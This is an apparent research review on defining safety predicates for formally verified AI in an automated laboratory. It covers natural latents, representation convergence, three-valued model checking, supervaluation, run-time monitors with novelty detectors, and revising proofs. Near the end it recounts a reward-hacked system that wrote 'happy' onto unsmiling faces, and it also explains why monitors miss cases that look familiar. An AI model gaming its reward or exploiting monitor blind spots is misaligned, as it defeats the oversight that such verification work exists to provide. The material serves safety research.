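Temperature approximately meets both conditions when X₁ and X₂ are the molecules at opposite ends of the box. Either end is enough to estimate the temperature, and once the temperature is known, examining one end adds almost no information about the other. (With many parts, a weaker version of redundancy requires only that Λ can be calculated when any one part is missing.) Not every system has a natural latent. An exact one exists only if the same value can be calculated from each part and the parts share no other information.

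To illustrate the conditions, suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two types of coin, one that lands heads 90 percent of the time and one that does so 10 percent of the time. Alice draws a coin and tosses it twenty times. Let X₁ be the first ten tosses, X₂ the last ten, and Λ the type of coin. Mediation holds exactly, because once Alice knows the type, the early tosses don't help her predict the later ones.

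Redundancy holds approximately, because either batch alone reduces Alice's uncertainty about the type from 1 bit to about 0.0027 bits on average. For example, nine heads in ten tosses is about 43 million times as likely from one type as from the other. Only a result of five heads and five tails gives Alice no information about the type, and that happens about once in 670 batches.

Now suppose Bob makes the same predictions about the tosses but explains them with a different latent variable, Λ′, such as the position of a lump of lead inside the coin. Wentworth and Lorell prove that

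H(Λ | Λ′) ≤ ε_med + 2 ε_red

The left side is the uncertainty about Alice's variable Λ that remains once Bob's variable Λ′ is known. On the right, ε_med measures how far Λ′ falls short of making the batches independent, and ε_red is the uncertainty about Λ after seeing only one batch. If Λ′ makes the batches fully independent, knowing it leaves at most 2 × 0.0027, or about 0.005, bits of uncertainty about the type of coin. Each batch reveals the type, so the type is part of the information the batches share, and Λ′ must contain all of that information to make them independent.

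The converse also holds. Bob could use the first batch, X₁, as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. He could also use X₂, for the same reason. Alice can be sure of translating her variable into both of these models only if each batch reveals it on its own. So among latent variables that meet the mediation condition, only natural ones translate into every such model.

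A safety predicate doesn't need to meet the mediation condition itself. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. She tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether most tosses were heads, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always gives the same answer, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's answer. Knowing that the answer is "mostly heads" doesn't make the batches independent, because a coin with a bias of 0.95 produces more heads in both than a coin with a bias of 0.6. The coin's exact bias does make them independent, and knowing it leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's answer.

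This theorem is relevant to de Blanc's example, in which a system has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature and then replaces its atomic model with a quantum one. If the new model explains why one side of the region is as warm as the other, its variables must determine the temperature. The theorem shows that a translation map exists, but gives no method for finding it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

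### When two models almost agree

The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else. The laboratory may not meet this requirement, because its owners would probably replace a model for predicting badly.

An earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, shows that two models whose predictions approximately agree can have very different natural latents. Suppose a channel carries a message of a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in a quadrillion. By the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure de Blanc used, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, because 50 bits of evidence would change either one's mind. But Alice's natural latent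 is the whole message, while Bob's is empty.

The post offers a partial fix. If Alice and Bob construct their latent variables in a particular way, what those variables imply about the message differs by only about 100 bits on average. The general version of this result weakens as the number of parts grows, and the post calls it mediocre. Whether the example reveals a defect is also debatable. Alice and Bob disagree about whether the channel works at all, so perhaps they should have different concepts of what passes through it.

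In *The Plan*, Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold but lists much that they don't provide. They identify which information a high-level description must contain, but not how to represent it. They may pick out the variables that belong in a law about gases or circuits without giving the law. There is also no general method for getting from the high-level description back to a realistic low-level state. He considers it a wide open question how trained networks represent the structure of their surroundings, which an engineer would need to know to find a predicate inside one.

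### Do separately trained networks converge?

Researchers have tried to measure convergence without first having a theory of it. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which is that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. They used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, did the same for its caption with a language model, and counted the matches. Stronger language models produced more matches.

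*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of matches depends heavily on how many pictures are available. With the original 1,024 pictures, a vision model and a language model agreed on 13.5 percent of the ten nearest neighbours, against about 1 percent by chance. With 15 million, they agreed on 0.8 percent. Two vision models, or two language models, still agreed on 35 to 62 percent in large collections.

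In a small collection, a vision model and a language model may both match a car with the only other car. In a large one, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption that names the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. When they measured ability with reasoning tests, they also found that agreement levelled off for recent language models.

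Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the measures can make larger networks look more similar even when their representations are unrelated. To correct for this, they shuffled which caption belonged to which picture and measured how much similarity remained. With the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on CKA, a measure that compares the similarities among all the items at once. On measures of nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are close together but not on the distances between them.

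*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) joined all the items into a tree with the shortest possible total length. It found that networks increasingly agree on the tree's links too, and took this as evidence of global convergence. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculated that about 88 percent of the shared links simply joined an item to its nearest neighbour. It also argues that the correction by Gröger and colleagues can remove a real trend, and that part of the fall in the larger collections comes from looking at ever smaller neighbourhoods. It considers global convergence an open question.

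Text models give more encouraging results. An embedding is the list of numbers with which a network represents a text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes vec2vec, which learns to translate one network's embeddings into another's without being shown the same text in both. For one pair of networks, the translated embedding was closest to the correct text's embedding 99 percent of the time. When texts were ranked by closeness, the correct one had an average rank of 1.19, compared with about 4,169 for a naive baseline. Vec2vec learned the translation from the structure of the embeddings alone, which is what de Blanc hoped to do for world models.

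Shared training data could explain much of this success. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the similarity between language models to shared design and data, partly because untrained models were more alike than trained ones (0.864 versus 0.612 on CKA, a measure of similarity between internal representations). *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that related concepts clustered robustly in three of four models, but synonyms did so in only one. This suggests that the models learned similar facts about which words occur together, but not necessarily similar meanings.

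In the laboratory, the broad agreement between models is probably enough to distinguish a technician from a flask. A safety predicate also has to classify a technician in an insulated suit and a warm dummy, and vision and language models agree least at that level of detail.

### A concept that reverses during a conversation

Even a single network may not represent a concept in a fixed way. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked in the language model Gemma 3 for a "factuality" direction, a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers that is high for true answers and low for false ones. They included examples in which the user had asked for the opposite of every true answer, so that the direction would track truth and not just the expected reply.

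They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. The direction still separated true from false answers about basic science. But on questions about the conversation's subject, such as whether the model has conscious experiences, the direction reversed, scoring false answers higher than true ones. When two copies of a chatbot argued about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. The model's answers could change just as sharply. After a role play about chakras, or spiritual energy centres, its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8 percent to zero, while accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 percent.

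Science-fiction stories had much less effect than conversations, and the smallest model tested changed little. Lampinen and colleagues therefore suspect that the network adjusts to whatever role it is playing, rather than changing its beliefs. They tested only a few conversations. Their results don't contradict the theorem about natural latents, which allows a model to encode the same concept in different ways. But an engineer who had tied "a human is harmed" to a fixed direction could get the wrong answer partway through a conversation, even with the same model.

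### Concepts that split and merge

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) treats changes in concepts as a normal part of learning. Hu divides an agent's recorded experience into parts, which are the agent's concepts, and requires that a short program can recover any missing part from the others. For example, three bits have this property if the third records whether the first two differ, because any two determine the missing one. Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition is stricter because each part must reveal the latent variable on its own.

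Many divisions of the same experience pass this test, so Hu prefers those with little "excess information", which is the extra length needed to describe the parts separately rather than together. New experience is added to whichever existing concept gives the shortest description of it. Over time concepts grow, shrink, split and merge. Greek astronomers had separate names for the morning star and the evening star, and later merged the two into one concept, Venus. More recently, astronomers narrowed the concept of a planet, leaving Pluto out.

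The technician's wired artificial hand is an awkward case for this competition between concepts. "Equipment" may give the shortest description of its motors and spare parts, while "the technician's body" may give the shortest description of how it moves when she reaches for a flask. Whether the model counts the hand as equipment or as part of her body could then depend on whether the laboratory has more repair logs or more video.

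Hu also explains how one agent could pass a concept to another with a small "seed", much as people can teach what an avocado is with a few examples. This resembles storing samples of gold and letting later chemists work out what they have in common. However, the concept formed from the seed can change again with new experience, and a proof about the old concept would not automatically cover the new one.

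### Which safety predicates could qualify?

"Gold" is a good candidate. If a nugget is cut in half, you can tell from either half what the whole was made of, and any model that explains why the halves behave alike must contain that information. But this doesn't settle what the word means. From either half of a lump of Radium G, you can learn that its nuclei have 82 protons and that its atomic weight is about 206. The theorem guarantees that both facts are preserved when one good model replaces another, but it doesn't determine which of them made something "lead" in 1913.

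The same reasoning gives a good result for "controlled substance", even though the drugs on the official list share no hidden nature. If you can tell from either half of a well-mixed solution which drug is in it, you can also tell whether that drug is on the list. The laboratory's actual formula does worse, because it is true of a flask with one stray molecule, and you can't detect that molecule from the half that lacks it. A threshold of a gram would survive a change of model more reliably than "any quantity".

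"Human" qualifies in its biological sense, since nearly every cell in the technician's body carries human DNA, but cultured skin cells in a dish carry it too. For "person" in the moral sense, and for "harm", the answer depends on what people care about as well as on patterns in the world. A reader makes this objection in a comment on *The Plan*, arguing that concepts such as "love" and "humour" may be natural for humans but not for an AI, because they depend on how a mind is built.

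Wentworth's *Why Care About Natural Latents?* offers a partial reply. It argues that people express their values in terms of their high-level concepts, so a system has to represent those concepts before it can learn the values. On this view, even if "harm" is not a natural latent, the things people mention when they explain it, such as bodies, burns and poisons, may be. The engineer could then define harm in terms of these and keep her definition when the model changes. She would still have to choose which combinations of them count as harm.

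She might instead rely on what people call harm, which appears in hospital records, court judgments and ordinary complaints. Any system that predicts these well probably needs some version of the concept. But such evidence is plentiful only for familiar harms, and there is none yet for a crushed wired hand.

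## What can be proved when a predicate is only partly defined?

Suppose a plan for the automated laboratory yields a drug on the official list with probability 0.001 and a disputed analogue of a listed drug with probability 0.02, and never yields both. The specification permits at most a 0.01 probability of making a controlled substance. A narrow reading of "controlled" excludes the analogue, so the probability is 0.001 and the plan passes. A broad reading includes the analogue, so the probability is 0.021 and the plan fails.

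The engineer may be able to prove something before people settle the dispute. She could give the predicate a third value, "unknown", check the plan against every acceptable reading, or assign each reading a probability and take an average. These methods give different results for the plan.

### A third truth value

In three-valued model checking, a predicate can be true, false or "?" in each state of the model. Bruns and Godefroid's *Generalized Model Checking* uses a logic that ranks "?" between false and true. "A and B" takes the lower of the two values, "A or B" takes the higher, and the negation of "?" is "?".

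An ordinary two-valued model checker can provably determine, in at most two runs, whether a property is true, false or unknown when a predicate is only partly defined. One run replaces every undefined value with the value unfavourable to the property, and the other uses the favourable value. The property is true if it holds in the unfavourable run, false if it fails in the favourable run, and otherwise unknown.

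*Probabilistic Model Checking of Incomplete Models* (Arora and Rao, 2017) extends the method to Markov chains. In the laboratory example, histories that certainly contain no controlled substance have a total probability of 0.979, those that certainly contain one have 0.001, and those whose status is unknown have 0.02. The plan passes if the first probability is at least 0.99 and fails if the second is more than 0.01. Neither condition is met, so the verdict is "unknown".

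This verdict is useful because it shows when the dispute matters. If the analogue had a probability of 0.005, the plan would pass at 0.006 even on the broad reading, and if the listed drug alone had a probability of 0.012, the plan would fail on any reading. Godefroid (2013), in *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification*, points out that three-valued models can both prove and disprove properties, with the same amount of computation as traditional conservative models that can only prove them. From a conservative check, the engineer would learn only that no proof was found, whether the plan was disputed or plainly bad.

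But three-valued logic sometimes returns "unknown" when the answer is the same either way. Suppose a product must go into a sealed cabinet if it is controlled and must carry a label if it is not. The robot seals the analogue in the cabinet and labels it too, so it has obeyed the rule whatever "controlled" means. The verdict nevertheless depends on how the engineer writes the rule:

- (not Controlled or Sealed) and (Controlled or Labelled): true
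- (Controlled and Sealed) or (not Controlled and Labelled): unknown

These formulas are equivalent in ordinary logic. In the second formula, the unfavourable run treats "Controlled" and "not Controlled" as separate labels and sets both to false, although no reading of "Controlled" would allow that.

### Checking every reading

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, avoids this problem by considering the admissible ways to make a word precise, called precisifications. Under this approach, known as supervaluation, a sentence is true if it is true on every complete precisification, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Fine illustrates incomplete meaning with an invented word, "nice", which applies to numbers above 15 and not to numbers below 13. "14 is nice" is then neither true nor false, but "14 is nice or it isn't" is true. Both versions of the storage rule are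 also true under supervaluation.

Bruns and Godefroid propose a similar approach they call the thorough semantics. It returns "unknown" only if some way of filling in the question marks makes the property true and another makes it false. They show that this takes more computation than the two ordinary runs.

Supervaluation can also preserve connections between disputed cases. Fine describes a blob on the border between pink and red. "It is pink" and "it is red" are both unsettled, but "it is pink and red" is false, because no precisification makes both words apply. Suppose the laboratory's plan could yield two forms of the analogue, each with probability 0.008, and everyone agreed that exactly one form should count as controlled, though nothing settled which. On either reading, the probability of making a controlled substance would be 0.001 + 0.008 = 0.009, and the plan would pass. A checker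 that marked both forms "?" would have to allow for a probability of 0.017 and return "unknown".

Oddly, the certificate would limit the risk without identifying which flask to lock up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related worry about supervaluation. Its supporters must accept the sentence "Someone was a child when *n* days old but not a day later", because every precisification of "child" draws the line somewhere. Yet they deny that there is really such a day.

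Supervaluation gives no verdict on the original plan either, because the plan passes on one reading and fails on the other. It does support a weaker certificate, that the probability is at most 0.021 on both readings, and the owners could decide whether that is good enough.

### Averaging the readings

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also allows for a probability distribution over specifications. If the engineer gives the narrow reading a weight of 0.7 and the broad one 0.3, the average is

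0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.021 = 0.007

and the plan passes. It would pass with any weight up to 0.45 on the broad reading.

There are other ways to use the weights besides taking an average. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, studied a robot that learns to lay a dinner table by watching people. If the teacher always puts down the plates before the cutlery, this may be a social convention or a coincidence, so the robot assigns probabilities to several possible rules. Shah and colleagues identify four reasonable criteria for satisfying a distribution over rules. They use these criteria to reward a planner, but the criteria can also produce a figure to compare with the laboratory's limit.

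| Criterion | Treatment of the readings | Figure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | uses only the narrow reading | 0.001 | pass |
| Maximum coverage | counts both equally | 0.011 | fail |
| Minimum regret | weights them 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.007 | pass |
| Chance constrained | drops the broad reading if a 0.3 risk of choosing the wrong rule is acceptable, and otherwise keeps both | 0.001 or 0.007 | pass |

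Shah and colleagues recommend minimum regret when a robot has inferred the rules from demonstrations, and maximum coverage when the rules come from different experts. A dispute between lawyers about an analogue is more like the second situation, so following Shah and colleagues' advice would probably mean rejecting the plan.

### When the dispute has no hidden answer

Shah and colleagues interpret each weight as the probability that a rule is the "true specification". That makes sense if the teacher had a rule in mind. It would also make sense in the laboratory if a court had already ruled on the analogue and the engineer had not yet read the judgment. Even then, the average of about 7 controlled flasks in 1,000 runs of the plan could mislead her. She should expect about one flask of the listed drug and 20 of the analogue, so the number of controlled flasks would be about 1 or about 21, depending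 on the ruling.

If nothing has settled whether the analogue is controlled, it is unclear what the 0.3 is a probability of. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, considers a selfish man, Alpha, who is about to enter a strange machine. Someone called Omega will come out, and it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. A broker offers Alpha an investment that would make Omega rich but use up the money for Alpha's last few parties. The table gives each outcome's value to Alpha.

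| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

If the machine gave Alpha an ordinary 50 percent chance of survival, investing would be worth 0 on average and refusing −40, so he should invest. When it is indeterminate whether he survives, Williams finds no comparable rule for combining the columns. He develops a model in which Alpha may reasonably act on either reading, perhaps choosing at random, but doesn't compromise between them.

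Random choice might suit an investor, but a laboratory that used it could approve a plan one day and reject the same plan the next. It is better to require the plan to pass on every admissible reading. Epistemicists hold that even vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know, but an engineer using this rule doesn't need to decide whether they are right, because the rule gives the same protection either way. Researchers already use a similar rule for uncertain facts. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) treats some outcomes as a group whose total probability is known but whose individual probabilities are not, and counts a strategy as successful only if it reaches its target however the probability is divided among those outcomes.

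The engineer can still use weights to rank the plans that pass on every reading, or to forecast how a court will rule, since a ruling is an event with a probability. But a forecast of 0.3 that a court will include the analogue doesn't make 0.007 a proof about controlled substances.

The strict rule blocks a lot of work if the list of readings is long. One eccentric reading on which caffeine is a controlled substance could stop half the laboratory's work, so someone has to decide which readings are admissible.

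### A product that passes on every reading

None of these methods helps with a difference that the model can't represent, such as the one between the two forms of methorphan in a model that ignores molecular shape. If the engineer assumes the product is the cough medicine and marks it as not controlled on both readings, all three methods certify the plan, even if it makes the opioid. The three-valued checker finds no question marks, supervaluation finds no reading on which the plan fails, and the average is zero.

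Fine did not tie precisifications to the vocabulary of any particular language, so in principle a precisification could separate the two forms. But a verifier can consider only the readings that someone can write with the model's variables. A question mark therefore covers only one of the three gaps in the laboratory's predicates, the borderline cases inside the model.

Menghi, Rizzi and Bernasconi (2018), in *Integrating Topological Proofs with Model Checking to Instrument Iterative Design*, make a related distinction between refining a model and revising it. In their example, the designer of a robot vacuum cleaner hasn't decided whether it should suck up dust while moving, so she marks that action "?". Replacing the "?" with true or false is a refinement, which doesn't change any definite verdict. Adding a new state is a revision, which may overturn earlier verdicts. Their tool finds the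 part of the model on which each verdict depends, and if a revision doesn't change that part, the verdict doesn't need to be checked again. This could save an engineer a lot of work after she had added a variable for shape, but it wouldn't help her discover that the model needed one.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using AI systems to find cases where two candidate specifications differ. Such a search could find disputed molecules before the planner does. But a search that used the laboratory's own model would miss the two forms of methorphan for the same reason the verifier did.

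### Predicates that err on the safe side

An engineer may be able to avoid a disputed predicate by using a stricter one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls a safety predicate conservative if meeting it is sufficient but not necessary for safety. For example, the engineer could permit only 40 compounds that chemists have already approved. The disputed analogue isn't among them, so the plan fails the stricter predicate, and nobody has to decide whether the analogue is controlled. But a laboratory limited to those 40 compounds can't discover a new medicine.

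Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, measured a similar loss in very small computing machines. A crude rule rejected any machine that contained a forbidden operation, even in a part that would never run. The rule never admitted an unsafe machine, but it admitted only 71.9 percent of the safe machines with three states and 47.3 percent of those with five.

A learned predicate can be conservative too, if its boundary stays close to the approved examples. Suppose chemists have approved reactions between 20 and 60 °C and forbidden those at 90 °C or above. An ordinary classifier might put the boundary halfway, at 75 °C, while a conservative one would put it at 60 °C. With the conservative boundary, the laboratory would lose any safe reactions between 60 and 90 °C.

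Whether it is safer to define a predicate narrowly or broadly depends on what it does in the specification. "Approved reaction" should be narrow, because it gives permission. In "the arm must not press on a human", the word "human" should be broad. But if another rule lets the robot start a dangerous reaction only after a human has confirmed it, "human" should be narrow in that rule, or a warm incubator might count as the human who confirmed. The engineer would need separate predicates for "possibly human" and "certainly human". Three-valued model checking in effect provides both, because its unfavourable run can set a word and its negation separately. This made it too cautious about the storage rule, but it is useful here.

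### Answering "don't know"

Some learning algorithms abstain where their data don't settle the answer. A simple version keeps every candidate rule that fits the labelled examples, answers when the rules all agree, and otherwise returns "don't know". With the temperatures above, it would approve a reaction at 50 °C, reject one at 95 °C and refer one at 75 °C to a chemist. Bengio and colleagues' semantic coverage has a similar purpose for a system that outputs probabilities.

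Such a learner returns "don't know" only when at least two rules give different answers, so the chemist's answer eliminates at least one of those rules each time. A learner that starts with 1,000 rules can therefore ask at most 999 questions, and if one of the rules is correct, it never gives a wrong answer.

That condition fails if every rule omits the variable that matters. All 1,000 rules might classify the opioid form of methorphan as a cough medicine, and the learner would answer with confidence. The condition also fails for the technician's wired artificial hand, because no rule about whether the hand is part of her is correct until people have chosen one. An answer from the chemist would therefore be a decision rather than data.

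How often a method must abstain to avoid errors depends on the property it checks. Pérez-Acle tested methods that gave a verdict only when they had conclusive evidence, using all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. The methods were never wrong. They determined whether a program ever performed a forbidden operation for 98.2 percent of the programs, but determined whether its output revealed a secret for only 42.6 percent of those whose correct classification was known.

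### Staying where the model works

A specification can also require the system to stay within the conditions in which people have tested the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a self-driving car whose monitors check the model's assumptions during the journey. If an assumption fails, a backup system takes over and keeps to a smaller set of core safety rules.

The model may still make mistakes within the tested conditions. If its error probability is at most ε per step, the guarantee over n steps falls to (1 − ε)ⁿ. On the narrow reading, the laboratory's plan uses 0.001 of the permitted 0.01, which leaves 0.009 for the model's errors. If the plan has 1,000 steps, (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰⁰ must be at least 0.991, so ε can be no more than about 1 in 110,000. On the broad reading, the plan fails even if the model makes no errors.

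This bound doesn't cover errors in classification, only errors in prediction. A model might predict the arm's movements perfectly while its predicate for "human" always excluded the technician's wired hand. The tested conditions also have to be described, and a rule that keeps temperature and pressure within their usual ranges won't detect a change in something the model doesn't record, although a monitor that compares predictions with measurements sometimes will. Restricting the system to tested conditions is also awkward for a laboratory, because its most valuable experiments may be ones nobody has tried.

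### A theorem about rulebooks

Even a perfectly defined predicate can be impossible to check in every case. Pérez-Acle's main result concerns a gatekeeper that reads computer programs and decides which may run. The programs can express any computation and have no time limit, and the gatekeeper may permit one only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proved that no such gatekeeper can permit every program that never performs a forbidden operation, such as opening a safe, without also permitting at least one that does.

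The proof uses programs of the form "run this computation, and open the safe if it ever stops". Such a program is safe exactly when the computation runs for ever. A complete rulebook would therefore provide a method to confirm, for every endless computation, that it never stops, but Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no such method exists. The gatekeeper can, however, confirm a violation by running the program until the safe opens.

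Pérez-Acle also showed how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A rulebook that makes no mistakes can't certify this program, so the search never succeeds and the safe stays shut. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's own checking procedure.

With a time limit, every program can be checked, but a checker that is always right must take roughly the whole limit on some of them. Such programs seem rare in practice unless somebody writes one to defeat the checker. In a test of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6 percent were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one that Pérez-Acle was able to identify. A gatekeeper can also settle for a checkable list that includes everything it must permit and nothing forbidden. The verifier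 for eBPF programs, which extend an operating system's kernel, works roughly this way. It admits only the programs it can prove safe and rejects some harmless ones.

The theorem is about computability, not meaning. Pérez-Acle notes that the forbidden operation is "a specified event, not a model of harm". One of the paper's examples is a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture about even numbers and primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Nobody knows whether the program is safe, but the question has an answer. Chemists, however, may analyse the disputed analogue completely and still have no answer to whether it is controlled. The theorem wouldn't apply to a laboratory plan with a fixed number of steps, since a computer could check each one, but the status of the analogue in the flask would be just as disputed.

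## Who or what should extend a predicate to a case nobody foresaw?

Someone or something has to notice a new case before anyone can decide it. This is rarely a problem in court, because one side in a lawsuit usually has a reason to raise the point. A planner that runs a laboratory overnight has no opponent to point out new cases, so engineers rely on a run-time monitor, a program that compares what is happening with the safety proof's assumptions.

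### Noticing the case

When an assumption fails, the monitor can hand control to a verified backup, a standard arrangement called Simplex. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a version in which the monitor also checks whether the system is approaching conditions in which it has failed before. The backup doesn't have to do the main controller's job, as long as it keeps the system safe or returns it to safety.

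A monitor can also connect a proof about a model to a real machine. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) starts from a proof that an abstract vehicle travels safely and makes progress. A monitor then checks whether Autoware, a program for self-driving cars, keeps its vehicle's behaviour within set tolerances of the abstract vehicle's. As long as it does, the proof should also apply to the real program.

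Falling back is not always simple. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) points out that for long-lived engineering files, such as designs and simulation results, there may be no single safe controller to switch to. The automated laboratory has a similar problem, because its robot arm can freeze but a half-finished reaction may need cooling for hours.

It is fairly easy to check an assumption about a measured quantity, such as a temperature range. Recognising that something is unfamiliar is harder. Researchers usually test this by training a network on a fixed set of image categories, showing it pictures from other categories, and asking a detector to pick out the newcomers. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) uses the two common measures of success:

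- AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 50 percent.
- FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95 percent true positive rate. As researchers usually define it, this is the share of unfamiliar pictures that a detector accepts when it is set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones.

*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) compares nine or more detectors of unfamiliar pictures on five collections. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant photographs, the detector ViM reached an AUROC of 99.25 percent and accepted only 3.2 percent of the unfamiliar pictures as familiar. On SSB-hard, whose categories closely resemble the familiar ones, GEN did best of the nine, but its AUROC was only 80.64 percent and it accepted 68.6 percent of the unfamiliar pictures. ViM had the best average across the collections, but it still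 accepted 36 percent.

Suppose the laboratory's monitor performed as GEN did on SSB-hard and checked one camera image a minute. In an eight-hour shift with nothing unusual, it would raise about 24 false alarms (5 percent of 480 images). It would still miss about two-thirds of the images that showed something new but similar to its training data, such as a technician with a wired artificial hand.

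A detector can also appear to improve by recognising which collection a picture came from rather than whether its content is new, which is the problem that the title of *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* refers to. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) discusses monitors based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past data to limit the error rate. That limit can be trusted only if new data follow the same distribution as the old, so the guarantee may lapse just when something unfamiliar turns up.

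### Why some cases raise no alarm

A monitor uses only its sensor readings and the model's predictions, so if two situations produce the same readings and predictions, it raises an alarm for both or for neither. For example, if the laboratory can't measure molecular shape, a monitor that has learned that the cough medicine form of methorphan is normal won't raise an alarm for the opioid form, and better statistics would not change that.

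A monitor can miss the wired hand even though the hand is visible on camera, because the model may predict the force on it correctly. A more sensitive monitor might flag the hand as unusual, but it would probably flag a new lamp too.

The technician herself knows that her hand is new and that she would mind losing it. Letting her report this before an accident may therefore help more than adding another detector, provided somebody has the authority to act on the report.

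### Revising the predicate and the proof

The most straightforward answer to the question of who decides is that people do, and engineers then redo the proof. In the laboratory, the procedure might be:

1. Suspend the plans that could involve the new case, and save the records that revealed it.
2. Find out whether the model can represent the case. If it can't, add a variable.
3. Decide the case, by extending the word, restricting it or coining a new one, and write down the reason.
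4. Apply the new definition to old records, to see which other verdicts it changes.
5. Run the verifier again.

Step 4 is easy to neglect. A clause that counts wired hands as part of a person might also cover the robot arm the technician controls through the same nerves. Checking the clause against old records could reveal this before an accident happens.

Certificates issued before the revision need separate treatment. Each one states that a plan meets a particular specification in a particular model, and this remains true after the specification changes. But people may no longer have a reason to rely on it. Suppose engineers replace Harm with a new predicate, Harm′, and leave the plan and the model alone. If Harm′ is narrower, the old certificates carry over, because every state in which Harm′ is true is also one in which Harm is true. If Harm′ is broader, the engineers need to examine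 only what they have added:

P(F Harm′) ≤ P(F Harm) + P(F Added)

Suppose the verifier has shown that a plan's probability of harm is at most 0.006, and now shows that its probability of crushing a wired hand is at most 0.003. The probability of either is then at most 0.009, within the limit of 0.01. If the second bound were 0.005, the sum would be 0.011 and the engineers would need a new proof. That proof might still succeed, because the sum counts runs with both kinds of accident twice.

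Adding a variable causes more trouble, because the old certificates then describe a model the laboratory no longer uses. They carry over only if the old model is a sound abstraction of the new one and the predicates in the two models correspond.

Britain's Safeguarded AI programme is developing tools to help with this bookkeeping. Ammann describes a database that would store certificates alongside the models they certify, preserve earlier versions, and check new facts without rechecking everything else. Engineers could then find every certificate that depends on the old definition of harm, but they would have more trouble reaching people outside the laboratory who have relied on one. Ammann notes that anyone who receives a proof from another organisation needs good reason to believe it concerns the system in question. Someone would also need to tell them that a definition had changed.

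An expiry date would help with that. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless someone has verified it again. A hospital that never heard about the new definition would then at least not keep relying on the old one indefinitely.

The main weakness of this procedure is that it is slow. Congress took seven years to revise its definition of hemp. A laboratory's safety committee could probably meet within a day, but a planner may come across new cases within seconds, and far more of them than a committee could read.

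### Letting the AI extend the concept

The AI system itself could decide much faster. Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, proposes building systems that extend human values to new situations at least as well as people do, which he calls value generalisation. Such a system would have to recognise when a situation was unfamiliar in a way that mattered to its values, work out which features were relevant, reach a decision, and then criticise and improve that decision, partly with outside feedback. Recognising such situations is harder than ordinary novelty detection, because the system has to treat the wired hand differently from the new lamp.

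The AI may create the unfamiliar case itself. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong describes a system whose reward came from pictures like those in the HappyFaces benchmark, where every smiling face had "happy" written on it. The word matched the expression until the system gained the ability to change the writing, which led to pictures of unsmiling people with "happy" written on them.

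Armstrong argues that better prediction won't settle how to extend a predicate to an unforeseen case. Scientists could refine the concept of heat and drop vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special force, because they needed only a model that worked. A system told to avoid human suffering can't drop "suffering" merely because its new model works without it. He adds that unlimited observation could let a system get its predictions right but would not settle all the moral choices it faced. This fits the distinction between undiscovered facts and undecided cases.

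Value generalisation is still mostly a plan. Armstrong wants to start with benchmarks, and acknowledges that the way to find out whether the idea is coherent is to try it. He expects success to make AI systems more capable in general, so he favours developing the approach in a company whose ethics board would own the dangerous ideas. He concedes that the board's power would be only theoretical if the staff were ready to leave and continue the work elsewhere. Under this plan, then, a few people would still make some of the most important decisions.

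A participant in the discussion of *value generalisation 2 the missing hole in ais abilities* claims that developers could test, and "to some extent prove", that an AI generalises human values as well as any human would. But if people have not yet decided whether crushing the wired hand is harm, there seems to be no human answer to compare the AI's answer with. Developers could prove something about how the AI reaches its answer, such as that it consults certain people, but they would have to choose those people first.

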